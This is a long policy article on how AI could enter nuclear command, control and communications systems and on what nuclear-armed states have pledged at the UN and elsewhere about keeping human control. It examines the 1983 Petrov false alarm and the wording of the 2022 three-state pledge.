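# What nuclear-armed states have said at the United Nations about AI in nuclear command and control

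## How AI can enter nuclear command systems, and where the UN discusses it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of people, procedures, sensors, computers and communication links a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold orders. Nine states have nuclear weapons and some form of NC3: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never declared its arsenal. As their armed forces adopt artificial intelligence (AI), several of the nine have told United Nations bodies that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into NC3, with none of the nine voting in favour.

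AI is a narrower term here than automation. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) uses it for systems that learn from large datasets rather than follow rules a programmer wrote in advance. Rule-based computers have been part of NC3 for decades, where they filter sensor data, calculate trajectories and format messages. The important questions are therefore which steps machines take part in and how much of each step a person can still check.

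### From detection to launch

The American system is the best documented. Some estimates put it at more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Other states organise their systems differently. India and Pakistan, for example, run smaller, more centralised structures under collective authority. But each state has to go through roughly the same sequence.

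Early warning starts with infrared satellites, which detect the exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars, which detect the missile once it climbs above the horizon. People see little of the raw data. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reported that American warning satellites removed most of the natural background on board and sent only about half a percent of the collected infrared data to earth. AI could do this sorting faster and pick out patterns over time that a fixed threshold misses. Its output would be an alert. Nothing at this step can fire a weapon, but everyone later in the process depends on it.

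Next, someone has to judge whether the alert is real. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, describes using two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, adds a personal judgement, and the assessment goes to the president over an emergency conference line. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to merge the sensor streams at this point, tell real warheads from decoys and reduce false positives. This step is formally far from a launch but closer in practice, because a president with only a few minutes will base the decision on the assessment and have little chance to check the evidence behind it.

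AI could also help prepare strike options. Military staff draw up strike plans in peacetime by picking targets, matching weapons to them and estimating the damage. In a crisis, commanders bring the president choices based on that work. Saltini and colleagues describe "adaptive" planning tools that would generate, compare and re-rank strike options as new intelligence arrives, with officers reviewing the changes before anyone acts on them. The leader would still choose, but from options the software had shaped. Kimball (2026), who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, objects to this use in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. Kimball would keep AI out of nuclear target selection altogether, and warns of leaders with little time to act and a menu of countermoves devised by algorithms.

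In the United States, the decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to the president, who must authorise it explicitly. The American decision-support systems that Saltini and colleagues describe do not make this decision, unlike the "machine that launches the weapon" of popular fears. They process information, suggest options and carry out decisions once a human has authorised them. The European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, judged that the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom seem to agree, at least implicitly, that the decision cannot be fully autonomous. There is dispute over how much of the work leading up to the decision "human control" also covers.

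After the decision, software already helps compose the coded order, which the Americans call an emergency action message. The order travels by landline, satellite, aircraft and very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submarines under water. AI could find a working route through jamming and damage faster than any human operator. This is, for the most part, one of the safer uses of AI because a human has already made the decision. But the same network also has to carry any order to stop, and the system fails badly if the first order gets through and the order to stop does not.

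Finally, crews carry out the order. They check that it is authentic, two people must act together, and electronic locks on the weapons require the right codes. At this stage, AI could help steer a missile or pilot an uncrewed aircraft, which affects where a weapon goes after a human has released it. An uncrewed nuclear platform that could choose its own time or target would be different, and much closer to what people commonly fear.

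A nuclear launch can be automated with simple fixed rules, without AI. Saltini and colleagues list a fully automated launch system among the technical controls that can make sure weapons fire when they should. They also describe "fail-deadly" components, which treat a loss of communications as evidence of attack and may trigger an automated response. A pledge limited to AI would not cover such systems if they ran on fixed rules.

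### Maintenance, planning and the conventional side door

Much of the AI used in nuclear forces plays no part in launching weapons. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists functions such as diagnostics, maintenance, stockpile management and security. If a program wrongly predicts when a bomber needs a new part, the result is a grounded bomber. A state can therefore say truthfully that it uses AI in its nuclear forces and mean only functions like these. It can also promise human control over nuclear use without changing its maintenance software.

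"Planning" can mean logistics, such as arranging a delivery of spare parts, or deciding which weapon goes to which target. Targeting is also planned in peacetime, but it belongs with use because the resulting plans are what a president sees in a crisis.

Much of NC3 also serves conventional forces, through shared satellites, data links and command posts. Specialists call this entanglement. If an air force adds AI to a surveillance network for conventional reasons, the AI's output could also feed into nuclear warning. SIPRI (2025), the peace research institute in Stockholm, argued that AI in non-nuclear systems outside NC3 can also affect nuclear escalation, for instance by shortening the time for decisions or by threatening the forces a state relies on for retaliation.

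### What could go wrong

The first worry is false or corrupted inputs. No nuclear-armed state has ever suffered a nuclear attack, so developers would have to train a warning model largely on tests, exercises and simulations. Mennesson and Harjani point out that a system can do well in simulated scenarios and then struggle in real operations. An adversary might also tamper with the training data (data poisoning) so that the model ignores a particular threat, and the damage could stay hidden until a crisis. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that experts, including former military officials, also fear that corrupted data could lead to a hasty or misguided launch.

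People may fail to catch a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Stress makes this worse. SIPRI adds that an opaque recommendation can make a leader more likely to act. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on a blog about Russian nuclear forces, says that an officer who distrusts a screen can telephone the higher command centre, but the call may not resolve the doubt if nobody there knows how the software produced the picture.

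Short warning times also push states towards automation, with or without AI. According to figures from Forden and colleagues (2000), a missile launched from a submarine in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected it. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) says that procedures for assessment and decision have to be almost automatic, which leaves little or no time to recognise or correct a false alarm.

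Supporters of AI reasonably argue that if software sorts the data faster, the president will have more time to think. Kimball instead expects AI to speed up decision-making, leaving less room for oversight of the decisions and the plans behind them. The outcome depends on whether a state's procedures reserve the saved minutes for checking or use them to react sooner, and on whether its rivals are speeding up too.

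### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system when the siren went off and the screen showed an American missile launch. The system then reported four more launches. Soviet radars gave the leadership perhaps 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites, added to the command system that year, were supposed to extend this to about 30. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview 30 years later, he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

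The likely cause was sunlight. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite on duty, the missile fields in Montana and the sun had lined up almost exactly, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor. They present this explanation as an informed guess. Soviet designers had chosen the satellite's shallow viewing angle to keep stray sunlight out.

Petrov reported a malfunction, although his instructions were to go by the computer readouts. He doubted the alert partly because other specialists watching the American missile fields told him they had registered nothing. He believed that the United States would open a war with a massive strike, so an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He was also suspicious of how cleanly the alert had passed 28 or 29 separate checks. He was never certain, and later put the odds that he was right at 50-50.

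The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is probably too strong. The BBC writes that retaliation would have been almost certain, but the Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb a strike before responding, and at least three layers of command stood above Petrov's post. If he had confirmed the alarm, the General Staff might have issued a preliminary order to ready the forces, then waited for explosions on Soviet soil before launching. Forden and colleagues, however, describe the launch arrangements of the time as unclear.

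Petrov's bunker used a conventional program, not AI, but he still faced bad input, pressure to trust the machine and only minutes to decide. Having a human in the loop did help, because Petrov had a second source of information, a view about how wars start that no sensor could supply, and the courage to break a rule. But he thought that any of his colleagues would have raised the alarm, so the episode is weaker evidence for human control as a safeguard than people usually assume.

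### Why most alarms can be false: an illustration

Petrov's 50-50 estimate was a hunch, but simple arithmetic shows why doubt was reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack is under way at 1 in 1,000,000 readings, and that the warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in only 1 of every 10,000 readings taken when there is no attack.

Now take 100 million readings. On average 100 of them coincide with a real attack, and the system catches 99. The other 99,999,900 are quiet, and 1 in 10,000 of those produces an alarm anyway: about 10,000 false alarms. So there are roughly 10,099 alarms, of which 99 are real. As a formula:

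P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

An alarm is real about 1% of the time. The rarity of attacks swamps the quality of the detector. Changing one assumption at a time shows what helps:

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | about 1% |
| The system detects 100% of attacks | about 1% |
| False alarms fall to 1 in 100,000 quiet readings | about 9% |
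| A second, fully independent sensor of the same quality must agree | about 99% |
| The second sensor must agree, but repeats 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms | about 50% |
| The prior chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 | about 91% |

A second independent sensor makes a missile warning far more reliable, while better detection adds almost nothing. This is a good reason for the United States to insist on sensors that use two different physical principles. AI could weaken this safeguard unnoticed. If a single model merges the satellite and radar feeds, one flaw in that model can corrupt both, and much of the benefit of having two sensors is lost even though both still work.

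The last row shows a different problem, one that engineering can't fix. If leaders believe that an attack is a thousand times more likely, the same alarm from the same equipment goes from almost certainly false to probably real. In a tense year like 1983, they might well believe something of the sort.

Real rates are secret, but some old figures are available. According to a report to the US Senate cited in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, US command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missiles in 1979 and 1980. Each call followed a genuine physical signal. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America, and none was an actual attack.

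Designers of warning systems deliberately trade speed against accuracy. Forden and colleagues found that the infrared wavelengths they believe Soviet satellites used produced fewer false alarms but missed about the first minute of a missile's flight. A state that brings AI into its warning system faces the same trade-off, and outsiders cannot see what balance it has chosen.

### Who can tell a nuclear-armed state what to do

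States discuss AI in nuclear command and control mainly in four forums, which differ widely in what they can do. Two of them, the Conference on Disarmament and the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, are not strictly UN organs, though the UN provides administrative support to both.

The General Assembly is the most open of the UN forums, because all 193 members have one vote each and none has a veto. Drafts on weapons go first to its First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. The same 193 members vote there in the autumn, before the full Assembly votes again. Assembly resolutions on these matters are only recommendations, but they can put a subject on the next year's agenda, request reports and set up meetings. Mennesson and Harjani think that even non-binding texts create expectations about responsible conduct, and that the nuclear-armed states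 oppose them partly for that reason.

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but a substantive decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The permanent members are the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom, so any one of them can block a rule about its own command system. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have no veto and would need one of the five to use its veto on their behalf. In theory, the Council could impose on those four an obligation that the five have never accepted for themselves.

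The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, limits the spread of nuclear weapons and obliges its parties to pursue disarmament. It defines a nuclear-weapon State as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and the same five states meet that definition. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and whether that withdrawal was valid remains in dispute. There are therefore five nuclear-weapon States but nine nuclear-armed states, and a request to the "nuclear-weapon States", read strictly, leaves out four nuclear-armed states. Usage is loose, however, and Mennesson and Harjani apply the narrower term to all nine.

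The treaty's parties normally hold a review conference every five years and by practice adopt its final document by consensus, so a single party can block it. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome, as Kimball notes. An agreed document carries political weight but creates no new treaty obligation.

The remaining forum is the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-state body in Geneva set up to negotiate treaties. All nine nuclear-armed states are members. The Conference also works by consensus, even when adopting its programme of work, and has not produced a treaty since the 1990s. Negotiations on a binding agreement on AI in NC3 could in principle start there, but any of the nine could block them before they began.

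## The first pledges of human control, up to 2022

France, the United Kingdom and the United States, three of the five nuclear-weapon States under the NPT, made the first joint pledge in a working paper submitted on 29 July 2022, three days before the treaty's tenth review conference opened in New York. Any party to the treaty can submit a working paper to a review conference, and only the governments submitting it need to agree to it. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) does not mention AI, but the seventh of its nine measures for reducing nuclear risk is a promise of "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons.

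Earlier that year, on 3 January, the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon States jointly affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine in February. By July the three Western governments were accusing Russia of "reckless nuclear actions" in the same paper that contained the pledge, so Russia could hardly have co-signed it. They probably put "responsible practices" in the title to contrast their conduct with Russia's, which would also explain why they presented human control as an existing practice.

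Six weeks earlier, Britain had made a similar promise that did mention AI. In its Defence AI Strategy of 15 June 2022, the UK Ministry of Defence promised to keep "human political control" of British nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It urged other nuclear states to do the same. The ministry thought AI might encourage escalation at machine speed, but might also give leaders better information and make a miscalculation less likely. The promise allows Britain to use AI anywhere in its strategic systems, provided that humans keep political control of the weapons.

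The American version appeared in the US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, published on 27 October 2022 (Congressional Research Service, 2022). In it, the government promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Much of this matches the three-state wording, but the American promise mentions the president and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The promise comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launch that does not mention AI. The review's short section on modernising NC3 does not mention AI either, although the plans there include "advanced decision support technology", a phrase that could easily cover it.

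### China and Russia on military AI

China and Russia had been discussing human control elsewhere, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular non-nuclear weapons. Its parties run an expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

China submitted its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021) to the convention's review conference on 13 December 2021. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2021), the disarmament ambassador Li Song called it China's first proposal for regulating military AI. In it, China asked major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage" and warned of strategic miscalculation and damage to strategic stability. It also wanted weapon systems to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. Diplomats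 mostly use "strategic stability" to talk about nuclear relations, so China may well have had nuclear weapons in mind. But the word "nuclear" does not appear in the paper, which can't be read as a nuclear commitment.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (August 2022) went into more detail. It proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined as those with all five of these traits: enough payload to kill, no human control at any point in a task, no way to stop them once started, indiscriminate killing, and an ability to learn that takes them beyond what people expect. "Acceptable" systems could be highly autonomous as long as they stayed under human control, and each country would decide how to regulate them.

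That would make the ban narrow. Even if China had meant it to cover nuclear weapons, a machine that launched nuclear missiles by fixed rules, with nobody able to stop it, would fall outside the ban because it would not learn, which is the fifth trait.

Russia was more reluctant. In its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts*, dated 27 September 2021, it accepted that humans must keep control over autonomous weapons, however advanced. But it wanted each state to choose the form of control, and argued that there are ways to control a machine other than operating it directly. Russia opposed a binding treaty and a moratorium. It also rejected two phrases that other countries were promoting, "meaningful human control" and "form and degree of human involvement", because it thought they had little to do with law and would politicise the debate. Ten months later the three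 Western governments used the word "involvement" in their nuclear pledge, a formula Russia would have found hard to adopt even without the war in Ukraine.

None of these Chinese and Russian papers mentions nuclear weapons, mostly because they were written for a forum on conventional weapons. In *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), Russia argued that the conventional-weapons treaty was an appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons. In 2021 it added that the expert group should stay within the treaty's scope. We can therefore infer very little from the omission about how either country runs its nuclear forces. However, both countries also belong to the NPT, which is entirely about nuclear weapons, and neither joined the three-state pledge.

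| Date | Source | What people are to control | Nuclear weapons mentioned? | AI mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Russian Federation | Autonomous weapons, by methods each state chooses | No | In passing |
| December 2021 | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "Relevant weapon systems" | No | Yes |
| June 2022 | UK Ministry of Defence | Britain's nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| July 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States | Actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Yes | No |
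| August 2022 | People’s Republic of China | "Acceptable" autonomous weapons | No | Yes |
| October 2022 | US Department of Defense | Actions critical to the president's decisions to start and end nuclear use | Yes | Not in the promise |

Only the British promise connects nuclear weapons with AI, and Britain made it in a national strategy, not in a UN forum. The July 2022 formula does not mention AI, although diplomats now quote it as a pledge about AI.

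### The three-state formula, word by word

The pledge opens with "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were presenting it as existing policy. They cited no earlier document, and a reader cannot tell how old the policy is or what it required. If it is long-standing, it dates from an era of rule-based computers and ought to cover them too, which would strengthen the pledge by extending it to fail-deadly systems that run on fixed rules.

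"Human" could mean anyone, including a president, a duty officer or a software contractor. The British phrase "political control", which refers to political leaders, and the American reference to the president are both narrower.

A person controls a process if they can determine its outcome or stop it, and is involved in it if they take part. Either is possible without the other. For example, an engineer who sets an alarm threshold in peacetime has some control over later alarms but no involvement in them, while a clerk who reads an alert aloud over a conference line is involved but has no control.

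On a strict reading, the "and" means that every action the pledge covers requires both control and involvement. Requiring involvement would then prevent a state from keeping the pledge by writing good rules in advance and leaving a machine to follow them. On a looser reading, the two words together mean only that people take part somewhere in the process, and "involvement" weakens "control". The grammar favours the strict reading, but the paper defines neither word.

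In the next phrase, "all actions critical to", the word "critical" greatly limits what "all" covers. The paper does not list the critical actions, give a test for identifying them or name a body to apply one, so each state judges for itself which actions are critical.

By one sensible test, a step is critical if its failure could change the leader's decision. Sensor filtering would count as critical, because a faulty filter can hide an attack or create a false one. But American warning satellites were already filtering most of their infrared data on board decades ago, with no person taking part in each choice. If the pledge combined this test with the strict reading of "and", the United States was in breach on the day it signed, so the pledge was presumably narrower.

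There is a possible yardstick in the US Department of Defense's own review, which lists five "essential functions" of nuclear command and control:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what it is
- adaptive nuclear planning
- conferencing, so that leaders can decide
- receiving and executing the president's orders
- managing and directing forces

That list covers almost all of NC3, so the pledge would be very broad if "critical" meant the same as "essential". But the department does not equate the two words, and a function can be essential without every action inside it being critical.

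"Informing and executing" extends the pledge to the steps before and after the decision. Informing covers warning and assessment, and probably the preparation of strike options. Executing covers composing the order, sending it and carrying it out. Oddly, the phrase omits "deciding". The drafters probably thought it obvious that a human decides, and the American text makes this explicit by referring to decisions "by the President".

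"Sovereign" reserves the decision to each state, with no role for the UN. The last phrase, "concerning nuclear weapons employment", limits the pledge to the use of nuclear weapons, since "employment" is the military term for use. The pledge therefore does not cover maintenance software. It is much less clear whether it covers a decision to raise the alert level of nuclear forces, which is not itself use but can be a step towards it.

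### Three readings of human control

In its narrowest sense, "human control" means that a person decides whether to launch. The United States and China used this sense in November 2024, when they affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

A wider reading of human control also covers the information behind the decision, so people would have to control the warning, the assessment of whether it is real, and the options that reach the leader.

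The widest reading of human control covers all nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including the links that carry orders and the systems that act on them. States adopted this scope in UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight over these systems.

The three-state formula falls somewhere between the second and third readings. "Informing" extends it to the second and "executing" partly to the third, but "critical" narrows it to an unclear extent. The British promise is closer to the first, because it allows any use of AI in strategic systems as long as political leaders control the weapons. But it applies "at all times", so it covers more than the moment of launch.

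Diplomats often fail to distinguish between these readings. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union stressed human control over "decisions to use nuclear weapons", then welcomed both the three-state pledge and the US–China one as progress towards it. But the US–China wording does not mention warning or execution, so a state could keep that pledge while breaking the three-state one. The EU also called on Russia and the other nuclear-armed states to "follow suit", without specifying which pledge they should copy.

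### A few minutes and a ranked list

A hypothetical case shows how much the choice of reading matters. A leader takes a call in the middle of the night and has about ten minutes. A US president could have that long between the first warning and the first explosions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Failures of Biden’s Nuclear Posture Review*.

Suppose software merges the satellite and radar feeds, discards what it classes as noise and reports an attack with high confidence. A second program ranks four ways to respond. An officer reads the warning and the list to the leader, who sees no raw data and does not know which options the program dropped. The leader picks the first option, and crews carry it out.

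The case fully satisfies the first reading, because a person heard the options, could have refused them all and chose one. It would do so even if the warning were false. The first reading rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it does not address the risk of a machine misleading a leader.

I think the case fails the second reading. The leader controls the choice but not the information, and the officer can only pass on what the software produced. A defender would reply that people do control the information, because they designed the software, tested it, set its thresholds and approved it for service. This is a serious argument, since people control plenty of machines this way. Russia made much the same point about direct operation.

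Control through design only works for situations the designers foresaw. Soviet engineers had designed against stray sunlight, but it still probably caused the false alarm of 1983. Petrov could ask people whose information did not come from the satellite. For the invented case to pass the second reading, someone would need evidence not processed by the software, and the authority to hold the alert back or mark it as doubtful. The leader's list would also always need to include waiting. A state that accepts control by design will say that the original case already passes, and a strict reading of "involvement" would settle that disagreement.

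The third reading includes everything in the second, so the invented case fails it too if control means a person checking each step. Adding an independent warning officer would still not be enough, because software may choose the route by which the launch order travels. Every modern NC3 system would probably fail this strict version. A looser version requires only that people supervise the system as a whole and can switch parts of it off, and the invented case might pass it unchanged. How closely people have to check matters at least as much as how many systems they have to check. A promise covering all of NC3 could in practice require less human control than one that covered only warning but required close checking.

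The three-state pledge is unclear on this case because the result depends on which action the government considers critical. If the government considers the filtering of sensor data critical, the pledge requires human control and involvement at that step, and the case breaks it. If it decides that the critical action was the officer's report to the leader, it can claim, on the same facts, to have kept the pledge.

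The US Department of Defense argued in 2022 that the president would have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, and need not launch on warning because US forces can withstand a first attack and still respond. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives the department some credit for this, but argues that the force posture as a whole is still set up for a ten-minute decision. Both points hold, because the United States does not rely on launching during an attack but keeps the ability to, so a president could still face that choice.

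More time would help a lot, because in an hour officers could compare the sensors, call the radar stations and find out whether anything had exploded. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information", two items above their human-control pledge. If they keep that promise, it may do more for the second reading than the pledge itself.

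### Is a vague pledge worth having?

The main argument for vague wording is that governments will accept it. Three states with different command systems agreed on one sentence during a crisis with Russia. A list of permitted and forbidden uses would have been far harder to agree on. The three also offered their measures for the 2022 NPT Review Conference to endorse. The disarmament and risk-reduction parts of the conference's draft final document included dialogue on "emerging technologies" and procedures to give leaders more time, but not the human-control pledge. The parties failed to adopt even this draft.

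Vague wording also protects secrets, because a state that publicly listed the steps it had automated would show its adversaries which links to jam and which data to corrupt. A general promise may last longer too, since a list of specific technologies would soon be out of date.

Other people can also make use of a general promise. The General Assembly cited the formula in 2025, although it credited only France and the United Kingdom. When asked about AI and nuclear weapons, British ministers have repeated the 2022 British statement almost word for word, as Luke Pollard did in the UK Defence Journal's *MoD clarifies AI use in nuclear operations*.

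Those answers also show how the government could use a vaguely worded promise to avoid a question. When Lord Coaker was asked what work the government was doing on AI in nuclear systems, he repeated the promise and added that research on the risks was under way, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Britain confirms AI will not be given access to nukes*. The ministry disclosed no specific projects.

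The pledge offers a rival even less reassurance. Each state decides which steps are critical, so it can automate another step, conclude that the step was never critical, and keep repeating the pledge. Because no outsider could point to an action that plainly broke it, a military planner in Moscow or Beijing who has to assume the worst would have no reason to stop doing so.

The secrecy argument is also weaker than it looks, because the three governments could have been much more precise in 2022 without giving away secrets. The United States already publishes its two-source rule for attack warnings, which does not tell an enemy how to defeat either source. A government could similarly promise that no attack warning will reach its leader based on a single AI model alone, or that a duty officer can always mark an alert as doubtful. Neither promise would reveal anything about the software.

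## Declarations and Security Council debates, 2023 to September 2025

In February 2023 the United States copied the sentence it had written with France and Britain the previous July into a document on military AI. The 2022 paper never mentions AI, so this reuse is probably why the three countries' sentence came to be treated as a pledge about AI. By the end of 2023 the sentence was no longer in the American document. It reappeared in a text from a 2024 summit in Seoul, and two months later the United States and China agreed on a much shorter version of their own.

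### The American declaration loses its nuclear clause

On 16 February 2023, American diplomats presented the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), a list of non-binding guidelines for other governments to endorse. They did so on the second day of the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea hosted in The Hague. REAIM is a series of intergovernmental meetings outside the UN. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the guideline on nuclear weapons, under which states "should maintain human control and involvement" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

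The wording is almost the same as in 2022, when three governments were describing their own practice. This time one of them was asking every state to adopt that practice, including the large majority that have no nuclear weapons. "Should" is also weaker than a promise. Even so, the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated the clause as a central proposal of the declaration and based its headline on it.

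The clause had been removed by November. Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and more joined within days. AGORA's archive entry for the 9 November version, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), summarises its guidelines on international law, oversight, testing, bias, safeguards and staff training but does not mention nuclear weapons. That summary may be incomplete, but CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, referred explicitly to the removal in a March 2024 commentary, which urged the United States to seek consensus on "the nuclear norms that were removed from the original version".

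The clause was presumably removed because some governments objected, since CNAS wrote of a consensus still to be found. A government that wants nuclear weapons abolished might well hesitate to sign a guideline on how to use them properly. If that was the problem, the United States gave up the clause to gain signatures. This was not obviously a bad trade, because most potential signatories had no nuclear weapons and the clause would have changed nothing in their armed forces.

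The American promise of 2022 still stood in the Nuclear Posture Review after the deletion, but a government could now endorse the main American text on military AI without taking any position on nuclear weapons. Britain, which Lawfare counts among the new signatories along with Japan, Australia and Singapore, added nothing to its earlier nuclear promises by signing. SIPRI lists the 2023 declaration among the efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons, a description that fits the February text but not the version that states later endorsed.

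### The Security Council's first debate on AI

On 18 July 2023, between the two versions, the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Britain, which held the presidency that month, had called the meeting. Its ambassador, Barbara Woodward, had told UNA-UK, a British association that campaigns on UN issues, that "autonomous weapons and nuclear" would be the two big areas of concern.

In the official record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres counted the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons among the developments he found "deeply alarming". He wanted states to agree on the general rule that "human agency and control are essential for nuclear weapons and should never be withdrawn". He suggested deciding such questions at the Summit of the Future, a UN meeting planned for 2024. Because his rule covers nuclear weapons in general,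 it extends well beyond the moment of launch and comes close to the widest reading of human control.

None of the five permanent members took up the proposal, and none of them discussed AI in nuclear command systems.

Britain came closest to addressing the subject. The foreign secretary, James Cleverly, told the Council that AI could "enhance or disrupt global strategic stability" and that it challenged basic assumptions about deterrence. "Strategic stability" and "deterrence" are both terms from nuclear policy. He also warned that AI might help states and other groups acquire weapons of mass destruction. But he did not repeat Britain's promise, made a year earlier, to keep nuclear weapons under human political control.

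The American representative, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, used his speech to ask all UN members to endorse the political declaration. He described its guidelines on a human chain of command and on reducing bias and accidents, but didn't mention the nuclear clause, which the declaration still contained. In hindsight, this could be a sign that the US government was already preparing to drop the clause, although any short speech leaves out a lot.

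France spoke about peacekeeping, cyberattacks, disinformation and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted humankind to keep "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments" and opposed the use of AI to seek military hegemony. Zhang did not connect the pause button with nuclear weapons, though it would be an excellent rule for a launch system. China had not made the connection in its earlier papers on military AI either.

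Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI at all. Its representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, saw no concrete argument for a link between AI and international peace and security, and expected a proper expert discussion to take years. He had asked an AI system about the link and read out its answer, which covered cyberweapons, autonomous weapons and disinformation. Neither the answer nor the rest of his statement mentioned nuclear weapons. He wanted the subject left to specialised forums such as the Geneva group on autonomous weapons, which works under a treaty on non-nuclear weapons. Russia also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, a position that would rule out one obvious way of checking that states keep a pledge.

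India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had no seat on the Council that year and did not speak.

Two members without nuclear weapons did respond to Guterres. Brazil argued against allowing any link between AI and nuclear weapons, and Ecuador shared his alarm. Brazil also thought the General Assembly was better suited to a long-term discussion of AI because every state belongs to it. Ghana also wanted the wider UN membership to take part.

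The clearest statement about the launch decision came from one of the two invited experts, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He said that humans should always keep, and be responsible for, "final decision-making on the use of nuclear weapons". This was his personal view, but the Chinese government affirmed much the same position sixteen months later.

The silence of the five has limited significance because the debate was about AI in general, each delegation had only a few minutes, and an omission there does not show how a country runs its nuclear forces. But three of them had already written a sentence on human control and submitted it to a treaty conference, and they did not repeat it in the Security Council when the Secretary-General invited them to.

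### The Seoul blueprint

The nuclear sentence reappeared in September 2024 at the second REAIM summit in Seoul. Nearly 100 countries took part, according to Fortune (2024), and the summit produced a non-binding text called the Blueprint for Action. About 60 states endorsed it, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

Vision IAS (2024), an Indian training institute for civil-service examinations, gives nearly all of the summit's sentence on nuclear weapons, which stressed the need for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use, "without prejudice" to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

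Everything before "without prejudice" is the three-state formula. The addition seems meant for states that want nuclear disarmament. They can now ask the nuclear powers to keep humans in charge of their weapons without accepting that those powers may have the weapons permanently. If objections on this point caused the American clause to fail in 2023, the addition may have made it acceptable to some 60 governments ten months later.

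Press reports both broadened and narrowed the meaning of the sentence. Fortune, which carried a report by the news agency AFP, quoted a commitment to human control "for all actions … concerning nuclear weapons employment". The quotation omitted the words "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", which made the pledge appear to cover every action rather than only the critical ones. The same report began with the much narrower claim that humans should make the "key decisions". RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the nuclear point as one of the blueprint's most promising for developing norms. But it summarised the point as human control over the use of nuclear weapons, leaving out warning and assessment, the part of the formula that went furthest.

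The United States and Britain endorsed the blueprint, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, an article on the summit. Its nuclear sentence repeated what both had pledged in 2022. It is a little odd that the United States accepted this wording in a text drafted with others when it had just removed the same words from its own.

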